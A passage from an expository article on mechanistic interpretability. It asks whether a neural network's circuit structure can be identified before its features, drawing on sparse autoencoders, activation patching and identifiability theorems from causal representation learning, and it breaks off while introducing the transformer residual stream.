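# Can circuit structure in neural networks be identified without first identifying the features?

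## Features, circuits and what it means to identify them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it does (a large language model has billions). Nobody writes down the procedure these weights carry out, so interpretability researchers try to reconstruct it. They look for features, the variables a network computes with, and circuits, the patterns of influence among its internal parts.

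Researchers usually think of circuits as built from features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the field's working assumptions: a network encodes variables in its activations, successive layers combine those variables in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can understand at some level. Researchers can show that one part of a network affects another without knowing what either part represents, even though finding a circuit made of features seems to require finding the features first. In the neighbouring field of causal representation learning, some theorems show that a causal graph can be recovered even when the variables in it cannot. Whether researchers can identify a network's circuit structure without first identifying its features depends on which structure they mean and what counts as identifying it.

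### Components, features and patching

At each layer a network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A layer of width two might produce (3, 1) for one input and (0, 2) for another. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

The architecture already divides the network into *components*: single neurons, attention heads (which copy information from one word's position to another's) and MLP layers (blocks of neurons that process each position separately). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize".

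In real networks, single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may spread over several layers, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore describe networks in terms of *features*, the variables they take a network to compute with. A feature is usually a direction in activation space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction carried gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a sum x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength on the current input (notation adapted).

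Defining what makes a direction a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions but don't firmly commit to any. Their intuition is that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" are mixtures of features. But the sum and difference determine both originals, so the two pairs carry the same information, and identifying the features requires some other criterion. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

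A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a smaller example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The sign of h shows which feature is on. This fails only when both are on at once, which is rare if each is rare. But a purely linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

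The main tool for finding features in superposition is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on the large one's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and non-zero strengths. The learned directions form a *dictionary*. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary entry that tracked, more accurately than the test set's official labels, whether sentences were grammatical. But reconstruction is far from perfect. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

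Researchers test how a model's components affect each other and its output by intervening on them, most commonly with *activation patching*. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers want to find where a model looks up the location of the Colosseum. They run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching components that handle grammar or language leaves the answer unchanged. Path patching is a finer version that lets the change reach only one receiving component, so it tests whether two components are directly connected.

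A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. The best-known example is a circuit for predicting indirect objects. After "John and Mary went to the store", a model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to groups of attention heads. According to the summary in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), some parts detect that a name occurs twice, some suppress the repeated name, and others move the remaining name to the output.

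### Identifiability and its ambiguities

The term *identifiable* comes from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every explanation that fits the evidence and obeys the stated assumptions. If all we know is that x + y = 10, then 2x + 2y is identifiable, because it equals 20 in every solution, but x is not. Measuring x + y again would not help. Identifying x requires a new kind of evidence or another assumption, such as x = y. If we assume x = y, the conclusion depends on that assumption being correct.

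Exact uniqueness often can't be guaranteed, so theorems usually state which ambiguity remains. A dictionary is identifiable *up to permutation and scaling* if any two dictionaries that fit contain the same directions, perhaps in another order and with other lengths. In symbols, D′ = DPΛ, where the columns of D are the feature directions, P reorders them and Λ multiplies each by a non-zero number (a negative one flips its sign). For example, the "cat" direction may be entry 7 in one dictionary and entry 12 in the other, and a strength of 2 may become a strength of 4 along an arrow half as long, but the entry still represents "cat".

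An ambiguity that allows *mixing*, where one coordinate blends several variables, does far more damage. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model whose first recovered variable seems to be speech and whose second seems to be music. If reconstruction is the only requirement, one can scramble the variables with any invertible function and undo the scrambling inside the decoder without changing the reconstruction error. The new variables may each be part speech and part music, so neither label has a stable meaning.

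Sparsity helps here, because a rotated sparse code is usually no longer sparse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a penalty on each coordinate's size reduces the freedom to mix linearly to reordering and sign flips. This result describes the symmetries of the training objective. It does not show that only one dictionary fits, because two quite different dictionaries could score equally well with no symmetry connecting them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes SAE features as underdetermined.

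How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier tolerates any invertible linear change of the variables (plus a shift), since such a change keeps separable classes separable. Steering a model towards a concept may need only the right subspace (the set of directions in which the concept lies), while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates. They also favour a "structuralist" reading, on which identifiability concerns the relations one can recover and leaves open which entities exist. This reading doesn't support finding circuits before features, because "structure" in their sense is whatever stays the same across all the explanations that fit, and a dictionary up to permutation and scaling would qualify. One would need a separate argument to show that a graph of influences also stays the same.

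### Three meanings of "circuit structure"

The phrase "circuit structure" covers at least three different objects, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others wide open.

The *component graph* has all the network's components as its nodes, and its edges are the connections through which one component can affect another. The architecture specifies these connections, so there is no need to infer them. Measuring the size of each effect requires interventions on stated prompts with a stated replacement value, but it doesn't require a feature dictionary or a hypothesis about what a head represents.

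The measured effect of a component depends on the details of the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that needs signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a run where both signals are corrupted does nothing, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough for C, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone does nothing. So the claim that "A has no effect on the output" is incomplete unless the researcher says which experiment produced it. But two researchers who agree on the network, the prompts and the patch are measuring the same number.

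A *task circuit*, such as the indirect-object circuit, is a subgraph selected because it reproduces the network's behaviour on one task. Evidence for one requires a set of prompts, a measure of the behaviour, replacement values for the excluded parts, and a threshold for how closely the circuit must match the network. A typical test overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from other prompts and checks whether the behaviour persists. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that researchers usually test only whether a circuit is sufficient and do not claim to have found the smallest one. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the chosen examples with others of equivalent meaning can yield a substantially different circuit.

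The third object is a *hidden causal graph*, a directed graph showing which hidden variables directly influence which others, where the variables are the network's features. It requires a dictionary for each layer and a rule for what counts as an edge. With these, one can either calculate the edges from the weights or infer them from experiments that change one feature and measure the others.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, built graphs of this kind from start to finish, assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions. They described each layer's activations along the directions of greatest variance, dropped the directions with almost no variance, and rescaled the rest. They then computed how strongly each coordinate of the next layer responds to each direction in the current one, and rotated the axes to line up with the main patterns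 of response (the singular vectors of the matrix of derivatives). They computed the edges with integrated gradients, which attributes a feature's value to earlier features by adding up derivatives along a path from zero to the actual activation. On a network trained to do modular addition and on a small image classifier, the resulting features mattered more to the computation and interacted more sparsely than those from a standard variance-based choice of axes. On GPT-2 small and another small language model, the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

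The same rule for drawing edges, applied to the same weights, would give a different graph in a different basis. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives a simple example. If one neuron's activation is always a fixed linear combination of the activations of other neurons in its layer, a better choice of basis removes one edge to every neuron in the next layer.

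### When structure is the weaker target

In a precise sense, it is nearly true that a graph is easier to identify than the features at its nodes because it contains less information.

Given the weights W and an agreed edge rule r, a choice of dictionary D for every layer determines the hidden causal graph, G = r(W, D). For an SAE, D must also include the encoder, because it determines when a feature counts as active. Each dictionary that fits the evidence yields exactly one graph, so there can't be more candidate graphs than candidate dictionaries, and evidence that identifies the dictionary also identifies the graph. The graph is the weaker target in the sense that it is never harder to identify than the dictionary.

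The rule for drawing edges must not depend on whatever ambiguity remains in the dictionary. "Draw an edge wherever the weight is not zero" meets this condition, because reordering and rescaling the features never turns a zero weight into a non-zero one. "Draw an edge wherever the weight exceeds 0.1" meets it only if researchers also agree on the lengths of the feature directions.

Identifying the graph is never harder than identifying the features, but it can be equally hard. It is strictly easier only if different admissible dictionaries lead to the same graph. This isn't guaranteed, so anyone who claims to identify structure without features has to show that it holds in their case. Theorems about hidden graphs prove it under their own assumptions.

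The argument doesn't apply to task circuits, because the weights and the dictionary alone don't determine a task circuit. Someone has to select it, and several subgraphs may satisfy the selection rule. Take the component C that needs only one of two signals, and suppose that A and B both supply their signal on every prompt in the test. Then A with C reproduces the behaviour, as does B with C, and so do all three together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the set of three but doesn't decide between the two pairs, even when every node is fully understood. Something similar happens in real models. In the indirect-object task, when researchers disable a head that moves the name to the output, a backup head takes over part of its work.

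The comparison also assumes unlimited data and leaves out the amount of computation needed. A graph can follow logically from a dictionary and still take a lot of computation to produce. Bushnaq and colleagues had to approximate their derivatives for transformers (the architecture behind language models), where the number of combinations of features and word positions makes the exact calculation computationally demanding. A rough map of influences might also take far fewer experiments than a good dictionary, and the logical ordering doesn't determine whether it does.

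### A two-edge layer in other bases

A small example shows how a graph can change while the computation stays the same. Suppose a linear map connects two successive layers of width two, and the graph has an edge for each nonzero entry of the map's matrix.

```
original axes            both sets of axes rotated by 45°

  | 2   0 |                    | 1.5   0.5 |
  | 0   1 |                    | 0.5   1.5 |
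```

On the original axes, the graph has two edges. The first coordinate feeds the first coordinate of the next layer with weight 2, and the second feeds the second with weight 1. If we rotate the axes of both layers by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are proportional to the sum and the difference of the old ones, like "cat + car" and "cat − car". The matrix on the right describes the same map in these coordinates, and it has four edges. A researcher using the original axes would report two independent channels, while one using the rotated axes would report that every feature influences every feature in the next layer. For a rotation by any angle θ, the off-diagonal entries have size ½ sin 2θ, ignoring sign, so the graph has two edges only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees.

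In general, if we change the first layer's coordinates by an invertible matrix A and the second layer's by an invertible matrix B, the map M becomes BMA⁻¹. Which properties of M stay the same depends on which A and B we allow. The table shows some cases, with a slash between the rows of each matrix. The shear adds the second coordinate to the first.

| Change of basis | New matrix | Edges | Rank | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
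|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 / 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Rotate both layers by 45° | 1.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Rotate only the first layer by 45° | 1.41, 1.41 / −0.71, 0.71 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.06 ± 0.94i |
| Apply the same shear to both layers | 2, −1 / 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.29 and 0.87 | 2 and 1 |
| Halve one coordinate of the second layer | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

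The rank, which counts the independent channels through the map, stays the same under every invertible change. It is the only property that does, since suitable choices of A and B turn any matrix into any other of the same size and rank. The singular values, which measure how far the map stretches space along its main directions, stay the same under separate rotations of the two layers. The eigenvalues stay the same when the same change applies to both layers, which makes sense only if the layers share a space. Every component of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, which might give the layers a shared space, but Yao and colleagues warn that equal width at two points in that stream is not enough to treat their coordinates as interchangeable.

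Each of these kinds of change can alter the number of edges. The rank sets a lower bound on that number, because a matrix of rank two needs at least two non-zero entries.

Whether such changes of axes are legitimate depends on where in the network they are made. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible matrix to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with different axes. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this freedom and makes the neurons' own axes special. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this kind of change to the last hidden layer of a digit classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations, a common measure of how alike two representations are, changed by 0.13 on average, and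 each input's ten nearest neighbours overlapped only about 72% with the original ten.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training delivers one particular set of weights, so geometry on those axes is a fact about the network one has. They reply that this fact is specific to those weights and the procedure that produced them, and that anyone claiming more must show that it holds across training runs. Fixing the weights also does little to identify a hidden causal graph, because it leaves open which directions to call features, and the 45-degree rotation requires only that freedom.

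A natural response is to choose the axes that give the fewest edges. Bushnaq and colleagues note that for a single input the singular vectors always do this, and in the example they are the original axes. If only rotations are allowed, this rule recovers the two-edge graph and the original axes, up to order and sign. It can recover the axes because the two weights, 2 and 1, differ. If both weights were 2, rotating the two layers together by any angle would leave the matrix unchanged. The graph would still have two edges, but the feature directions could point anywhere, so the structure would be strictly easier to identify than the features.

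If arbitrary invertible changes of axes are allowed, then for any axes in the first layer there are matching axes in the second that turn the map into two parallel edges. Minimizing the number of edges therefore gives a unique graph (up to relabelling) without constraining the first layer's features at all. But that graph contains only the map's rank, so the structure is easy to identify without the features because there is so little of it.

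When each layer is drawn as a single node, the edge from the first layer to the second appears in every row of the table and in any other basis, because no invertible change of coordinates can turn a non-zero matrix into zero. This is the coarsest version of the component graph. It doesn't refer to directions inside a layer, so it can be drawn without identifying features, but it also can't distinguish two separate channels from four crossing ones.

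## Theorems that recover a hidden causal graph without its variables

Proofs in causal representation learning show that different admissible choices of variables can lead to the same graph. The field assumes that *hidden variables*, which nobody measures directly, influence one another and generate the data. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of gene expression. A laboratory measures the activity of many genes in each cell, but the variables of causal interest may be a few biological processes that each drive many genes. The goal is to recover these processes and the causal graph that connects them. In a neural network, the hidden variables would be features and the measurements would be activations, though a trained network may not meet the theorems' assumptions.

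Moran and Aragam treat the variables and the graph as separate targets, and point out that identifying one doesn't identify the other. Someone who knew the exact joint distribution of two dependent hidden variables could factor it as p(z₁)p(z₂ | z₁) or as p(z₂)p(z₁ | z₂), so it fits an arrow in either direction. In this setting, researchers have no weights from which to calculate the edges, and must infer them from data.

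These theorems require data in which something about the hidden variables changes. A *hard* intervention cuts a variable off from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and gives it a new distribution. A *soft* intervention changes how the variable depends on its parents without cutting it off. An *environment* is a dataset collected under one set of conditions. All environments share the same *mixing*, the function that turns hidden variables into observations.

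### A graph read from patterns of dependence

Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph without estimating the hidden variables. They assume a *measurement model*, in which no arrow starts at an observed variable. The full graph then consists of the hidden causal graph and the arrows from hidden variables to observed ones. The relationships may be nonlinear and noisy, and the number of hidden variables may be unknown. The researcher has one dataset without interventions and one for a hard intervention on each hidden variable, but doesn't know which variable each intervention targeted.

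Each dataset has a *dependency graph*, which joins two observed variables if they are statistically dependent. Under the theorem's assumptions, two observed variables are dependent exactly when they share a hidden ancestor. The observed variables that a hidden variable affects directly therefore form a *clique*, a set in which every pair is joined.

Suppose that H1 influences H2, that H1 affects the observations X1 and X2, and that H2 affects X3 and X4.

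| Target of the hard intervention | Hidden edge | Largest cliques |
|---|---|---|
| None | H1 → H2 | {X1, X2, X3, X4} |
| H1 | H1 → H2 | {X1, X2, X3, X4} |
| H2 | removed | {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} |

With no intervention, H1 is upstream of all four observations, so they form one clique. Intervening on H1 removes no edge, because H1 has no parents. Intervening on H2 removes the edge from H1 to H2, which splits the clique.

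The researcher finds the hidden variables by looking for sets of observations that stay in one clique in every environment and can't be enlarged. There are two such sets, {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, so there are two hidden variables, H1 and H2, each with one set as its observed children. Without interventions, all four observations belong to one clique, so an edge must connect H1 and H2.

The researcher still can't tell which way the arrow between H1 and H2 points. If it ran from H2 to H1, intervening on H1 would split the clique and intervening on H2 would leave it whole, so the researcher would see the same three dependency graphs, two whole and one split. Knowing which variable each intervention targeted would determine the direction, because a hard intervention removes only arrows that point at its target.

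Jiang and Aragam call an edge x → y *isolated* if x has no parents and y has no parent except x. H1 → H2 meets both conditions. They prove that the graph can be recovered except for the directions of isolated edges, and that patterns of independence cannot determine those directions when the targets are unknown.

Reversing one isolated edge can make another edge isolated. In the chain H1 → H2 → H3, only the first edge is isolated. Reversing it gives H1 ← H2 → H3, where the edge between H2 and H3 is now isolated too, and reversing that edge gives H1 ← H2 ← H3. All three graphs produce the same dependency patterns. In H1 → H2 ← H3, neither edge is isolated, and both directions are identifiable because the observations below H1 are independent of those below H3.

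Other information in the data can sometimes orient an isolated edge. In the four-observation example, the intervention that splits the clique would normally change the distribution of X3 and X4 but not that of X1 and X2, which suggests that H2 was the target. But a hard intervention could replace H2 with an independent variable that has the same distribution, and then neither pair would change. Orienting the edge this way requires assuming that this doesn't happen, and Jiang and Aragam don't make that assumption.

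They make several other assumptions. Every hidden variable must be the target of some intervention. Two observations with a common hidden ancestor must be dependent in the data, so influences along different paths can't cancel out. And whenever two hidden variables are unconnected in some environment, each must have an observed child such that the two children are also unconnected. Dense mixing violates this last condition. If every hidden variable affected every observation, every dependency graph would be complete, with or without an intervention, and would contain no information about the hidden graph. Jiang and Aragam show by counterexample that if any one of these conditions fails while the others hold, two different graphs can fit the same data.

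They also assume that the true graph is *maximal*, meaning that adding any edge would change the pattern of dependencies. Without this assumption, a graph with fewer edges might fit equally well.

Some observations may also stay together in every environment without sharing a hidden parent. In one example from the paper, X5 and X6 belong to the clique {X1, X2, X5, X6} under one intervention and to {X3, X5, X6} under another, but no single hidden variable affects both directly. Jiang and Aragam call such a set an *imaginary subset*, because it seems to indicate a hidden variable that doesn't exist. Their main theorem assumes that there are no imaginary subsets. They prove that none can occur if only one hidden variable lacks parents, as in the four-observation example. They also show how to recover the graph when imaginary subsets do occur, provided that every hidden variable has at least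 one observed child with no other parent.

In simulations with quadratic relationships, the method was nearly perfect on very small graphs. With two hidden and five observed variables, the estimated graph differed from the true one by 0.01 edge changes on average. With four hidden and eight observed variables, the difference was between 2 and 3 edge changes, depending on how the graphs were generated. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of each distribution, and the paper leaves for future work how much data is needed.

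### An exact graph over blended variables

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, allow every observation to depend on every hidden variable, provided that the mixing is invertible. Their main theorem concerns linear models, which have this form (notation adapted):

```
z = A z + noise        x = F z
```

Here z lists the hidden variables, x lists the observations, A contains the edge weights of the hidden graph, and F is the mixing matrix. All the weights in A may change between environments, as long as the graph and the mixing stay the same. Nobody has to intervene on one variable at a time or know what changed.

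Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the graph is then identifiable exactly, up to the names of its nodes, but that a recovered variable may still be a blend of the true one and its *surrounding* parents. Variable i is a surrounding parent of j if i is a parent of j and of every child of j. Because i also affects j's children directly, part of j's effect on a child can look like an effect of i.

If j has no children, the second half of the definition holds trivially, and all of j's parents surround it. Any hidden graph with at least one edge contains a childless variable that has a parent, which can be found by following the arrows forward until they stop. So this theorem leaves at least one variable blended in every such graph.

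The theorem has four main assumptions:

- There are at least as many environments as hidden variables, and every edge has a non-zero weight in every environment.
- The mixing matrix has full column rank, so the observations determine the hidden variables. There can't be more hidden variables than observations.
- The noise terms are independent of one another, at most one of them is Gaussian, and no two have the same distribution.
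- The weights vary enough. For a variable with two parents, the pair of incoming weights in each environment is a point in a plane, and these points must not all lie on one line. For a variable with one parent, the weight must take at least two values. The same idea extends to more parents.

The third assumption makes it possible to recover the noise terms first. In each environment, independent component analysis (a standard method for separating independent sources from a linear mixture) finds the combinations of observations that yield the noise terms. These terms can then be matched across environments because their distributions differ from one another.

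Up to scale, each noise term equals a hidden variable minus the weighted sum of its parents. When the weights change, the combination of observations that yields this noise term also changes. Across all environments, these combinations span a space whose dimension is one more than the number of parents. For the graph with edges 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3, the dimensions are 1, 2 and 3, while for the chain 1→2→3 they are 1, 2 and 2.

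These dimensions don't depend on the coordinates chosen for the hidden variables. For a single map between two layers, arbitrary changes of axes preserved only the rank. Here each environment has its own matrix, and the same unknown change of coordinates applies to all of them, so how their rows vary together is preserved too. The algorithm uses this to find each variable's parents. It starts with a variable whose space has dimension 1, which must have no parents. It then takes another variable's space and removes the directions that belong to the variables already placed, one variable at a time. If removing a variable's directions lowers the dimension, that variable is a parent.

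### Why some blends preserve the graph

The graph with edges 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3 has these equations, in which the weights a, b and c differ between environments:

```
z1 = e1
z2 = a z1 + e2
z3 = b z1 + c z2 + e3
```

Now replace z2 with the blend v2 = z2 + k z1, where k is a constant. Substituting z2 = v2 − k z1 gives

```
v2 = (a + k) z1 + e2
z3 = (b − ck) z1 + c v2 + e3
```

These equations have the same noise terms. They also have the same three edges, unless k = −a or k = b/c in some environment, which makes one of the new weights zero. A finite number of environments rules out only a finite number of values, so almost any k will do. If the columns of F are f1, f2 and f3, replacing f1 with f1 − k f2 compensates for the blend exactly, so the observations don't change either.

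The table gives a numerical case with three environments and k = 1.

| Environment | True weights (1→2, 1→3, 2→3) | Weights after the blend |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Second | 2, 1, 3 | 3, −2, 3 |
| Third | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |

Both columns satisfy the assumption that the weights vary enough, so no amount of data from these environments could favour one over the other.

In the chain 1→2→3 there is no direct edge from 1 to 3, so b = 0. The same blend now gives

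```
v2 = (a + k) z1 + e2
z3 = −ck z1 + c v2 + e3
```

This solution has an edge from 1 to 3 that the true graph lacks. The edge's weight is always −k times the weight on 2→3, so the points for variable 3 all lie on one line, and the assumption about varying weights rules the solution out. Therefore z2 is identifiable up to scale. But v3 = z3 + k z2 can still replace z3, because v3 = (c + k) z2 + e3 has the same single edge from 2 to 3 unless c + k is zero in some environment.

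Both graphs contain a surrounding parent. In the first, variable 1 surrounds variable 2, because 2's only child, variable 3, is also a child of 1. In the chain, 3 is not a child of 1, so nothing surrounds 2, but 2 surrounds 3 because 3 has no children.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable in their setting. For any model that meets the assumptions, they construct another with the same graph and observations, in which every variable is blended with all its surrounding parents. Knowing the true graph and noise terms wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, as the example shows, because the blend changes neither. Changing only one variable in each environment wouldn't resolve it either, as long as the interventions were soft.

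In their simulations, too, the algorithm usually recovered the graph but not all of the variables. They generated 100 models with five hidden variables, 30 with eight and 30 with ten. The algorithm recovered about 80% of the graphs in each group, although its performance was quite sensitive to the threshold for deciding when a dimension had dropped. They measured the error in each recovered variable against both the true variable and the closest blend of the true variable with its surrounding parents. Both errors were small for variables without surrounding parents. For the others, the error against the true variable was much larger, and often close to its maximum.

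### Nonlinear mixing

Linear mixing is a strong restriction. Jin and Syrgkanis also extend the result to any smooth invertible mixing and to nonlinear relationships among the hidden variables. This extension requires several soft interventions on each variable, with the environments grouped by the variable they target. It again recovers the exact graph, with the same surrounding-parent ambiguity. However, the environments are hard to group when the targets have not been identified.

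Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) do not need the groups in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. They allow environments to change several hidden variables at once, in unknown ways, but require each hidden variable to be a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, whose size may also depend on the parents. A 2026 revision withdraws the claim that their result is stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's, because both results leave the same ambiguity.

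Their method finds arrows by looking for childless variables. In the simpler version, where the size of the noise doesn't depend on the parents, the logarithm of the joint density is a sum with one term for each variable:

```
−(zi − fi(parents of zi))² / (2 σi²)  +  constant
```

A variable with no children appears only in its own squared term. Differentiating twice with respect to it gives the constant −1/σᵢ², so every further derivative is zero. A variable with children also appears inside their functions, and if those functions are nonlinear, its second derivative generally isn't constant. Third derivatives can therefore be used to find which variable comes last. Its neighbours in the undirected dependence graph are its parents, and the procedure then repeats on the remaining variables.

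The nonlinear method needs far more environments than the linear one. By Ng and colleagues' formula, a three-variable chain needs at least 14, whereas the linear theorem needs three. The nonlinear theorem also requires Gaussian noise, while the linear one requires mostly non-Gaussian noise. The nonlinear theorem fails if all the functions are linear in every environment, because every third derivative is then zero.

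Ng and colleagues tested their method on two three-variable graphs, one of them the chain 1→2→3. The first two recovered variables each matched one true variable. The third was a mixture of z3 and z2, as the algebra for the chain predicts.

The restriction on the noise makes the arrows identifiable in their theorem. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, allow any smooth relationships among the hidden variables. They assume that the distributions change enough between environments, and choose the solution with the fewest edges. This recovers only the *moral graph*, an undirected graph that joins each variable to its parents and joins any two parents of the same child.

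For 1→2←3, the moral graph is an undirected triangle, which links 1 and 3 even though neither influences the other. Each recovered variable may depend on all three true ones. In general, a variable can be mixed with any neighbour that is adjacent to all of the first variable's other neighbours. In the chain 1→2→3, variable 2 is still identifiable, but variable 1 can now be mixed with its child, variable 2.

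### When the variables are as easy as the graph, or neither is identifiable

Hard interventions can make it possible to identify the variables as well as the graph. In the chain example, a hard intervention on z3 makes it independent of z2. The blend v3 = z3 + k z2 still depends on z2, which could not happen under a hard intervention on v3. Jin and Syrgkanis use this example to explain why soft interventions are fundamentally weaker, even though a soft intervention can approximate a hard one arbitrarily closely.

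von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that two different hard interventions on each variable identify both the variables and the graph. Each variable is then unique except for its name and an invertible rescaling. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function and the hidden relationships can take any form. The researcher must know how many hidden variables there are and which two datasets share a target, though not what the target is.

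The proof compares the two datasets that share a target. In each, the joint density is a product of one factor for each variable given its parents. Only the target's factor differs between the datasets, so the others cancel when one density is divided by the other. Hard interventions cut the target off from its parents, so this ratio depends only on the target. In any other solution, the ratio must also depend on a single coordinate, so that coordinate is a function of only the target. With soft interventions, the ratio would also depend on the target's parents, so the coordinate could mix the target with its parents.

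In this proof, von Kügelgen and colleagues identify the variables first. They then show that once each coordinate corresponds to one true variable, the two graphs must match, because any difference would imply an independence that the true variables don't have. Jin and Syrgkanis first prove that the graphs are equal, then use this to limit the blending. The order depends on the interventions, so the theorems don't establish a general rule that structure comes first.

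Von Kügelgen and colleagues recover the causal graph of two hidden variables from only an undisturbed dataset and one hard intervention on each variable, provided that the distributions aren't specially tuned to one another. Independence patterns alone could not determine the direction of the single edge between the variables. In experiments, the researchers fitted a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of intervention targets. The model with the correct structure usually fitted best, and only that model recovered the true variables.

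Evidence can also be too weak to determine the exact graph. Ng and colleagues list several theorems about soft interventions that recover only *ancestry*, meaning which variables are upstream of which, directly or through others. The chain 1→2→3 has the same ancestry with or without an extra edge 1→3, so these results can't distinguish the two graphs. Moran and Aragam describe one such result, in which recovering the graph itself requires also assuming sparsity.

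In the numerical example, an edge can disappear when there are too few environments. If a researcher has only the first two and defines v2 = z2 − 0.5 z1 and v3 = z3 − 2.5 z1, the weight on 1→3 becomes b + 0.5c − 2.5. This is zero in both environments, so a chain fits the data perfectly. In the third environment the weight is 2.5, and the edge reappears. Jin and Syrgkanis generalize this construction to prove that if each soft intervention changes only one variable, the number of interventions needed for d hidden variables can grow in proportion to d². When every weight changes at once, d environments are enough.

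If the environments change only the noise and leave the weights a, b and c fixed, even ancestry can't be recovered. One can take e1, e2 and e3 as the hidden variables, draw no edges between them, and absorb the weights into the mixing. This model fits every environment, so neither the graph nor the variables are identifiable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make this argument for general models to explain why they require hard interventions. They add that with arbitrary nonlinear mixing and a single dataset, even independent noise terms are not identifiable.

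### What an exact graph leaves open

The two main theorems separate the graph from its variables in different ways. Jiang and Aragam recover the graph without recovering the variables. They use only the dependencies among observations, so the mixing need not be invertible. Their theorem applies even when the measurements are too noisy to determine the value of H1 in a particular sample. But the theorem describes each node only by what it directly affects. H1 is whatever directly affects X1 and X2, and the theorem provides no way to compute it. Reading or changing H1 would require another method.

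Jin and Syrgkanis's algorithm returns a formula for every hidden variable, and their theorem specifies which other hidden variables may be mixed into it. A variable without surrounding parents is identifiable up to scale, so anyone who knows the graph can tell which recovered variables to trust. The result requires an invertible mixing function. The linear version identifies the graph before the hidden variables, but it must first recover the independent noise terms, which are themselves variables.

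An exact graph also leaves the strengths of its edges uncertain. A researcher who has only the graph can say that variable 1 directly influences variable 2, but not in which environment the influence is strongest. In the numerical example, the true weights on 1→2 are 1, 2 and 3 in the three environments. Setting k = −4 turns them into −3, −2 and −1 while keeping all three edges in every environment, so the influence appears strongest in the first environment instead of the third. Rescaling the variables can't undo this, because it multiplies all three weights by the same number. By contrast, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that when hard interventions identify the variables up to rescaling, a standard information-based measure of causal strength has the same value in every solution.

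## Circuits over attention heads, layers and weights that need no features

Researchers can search a trained transformer for task circuits without first finding features, because the architecture already defines a graph whose components are attention heads and MLP layers. In causal representation learning, by contrast, researchers have to infer both the nodes and the edges of the graph from data.

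### The graph that the residual stream defines

A transformer's components communicate through the residual stream, the running total that each of them reads from and adds to. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe what one layer does to the stream with this equation (notation adapted):

```
x(i+1) = x(i) + h(i,1) + h(i,2) + … + m(i)
```

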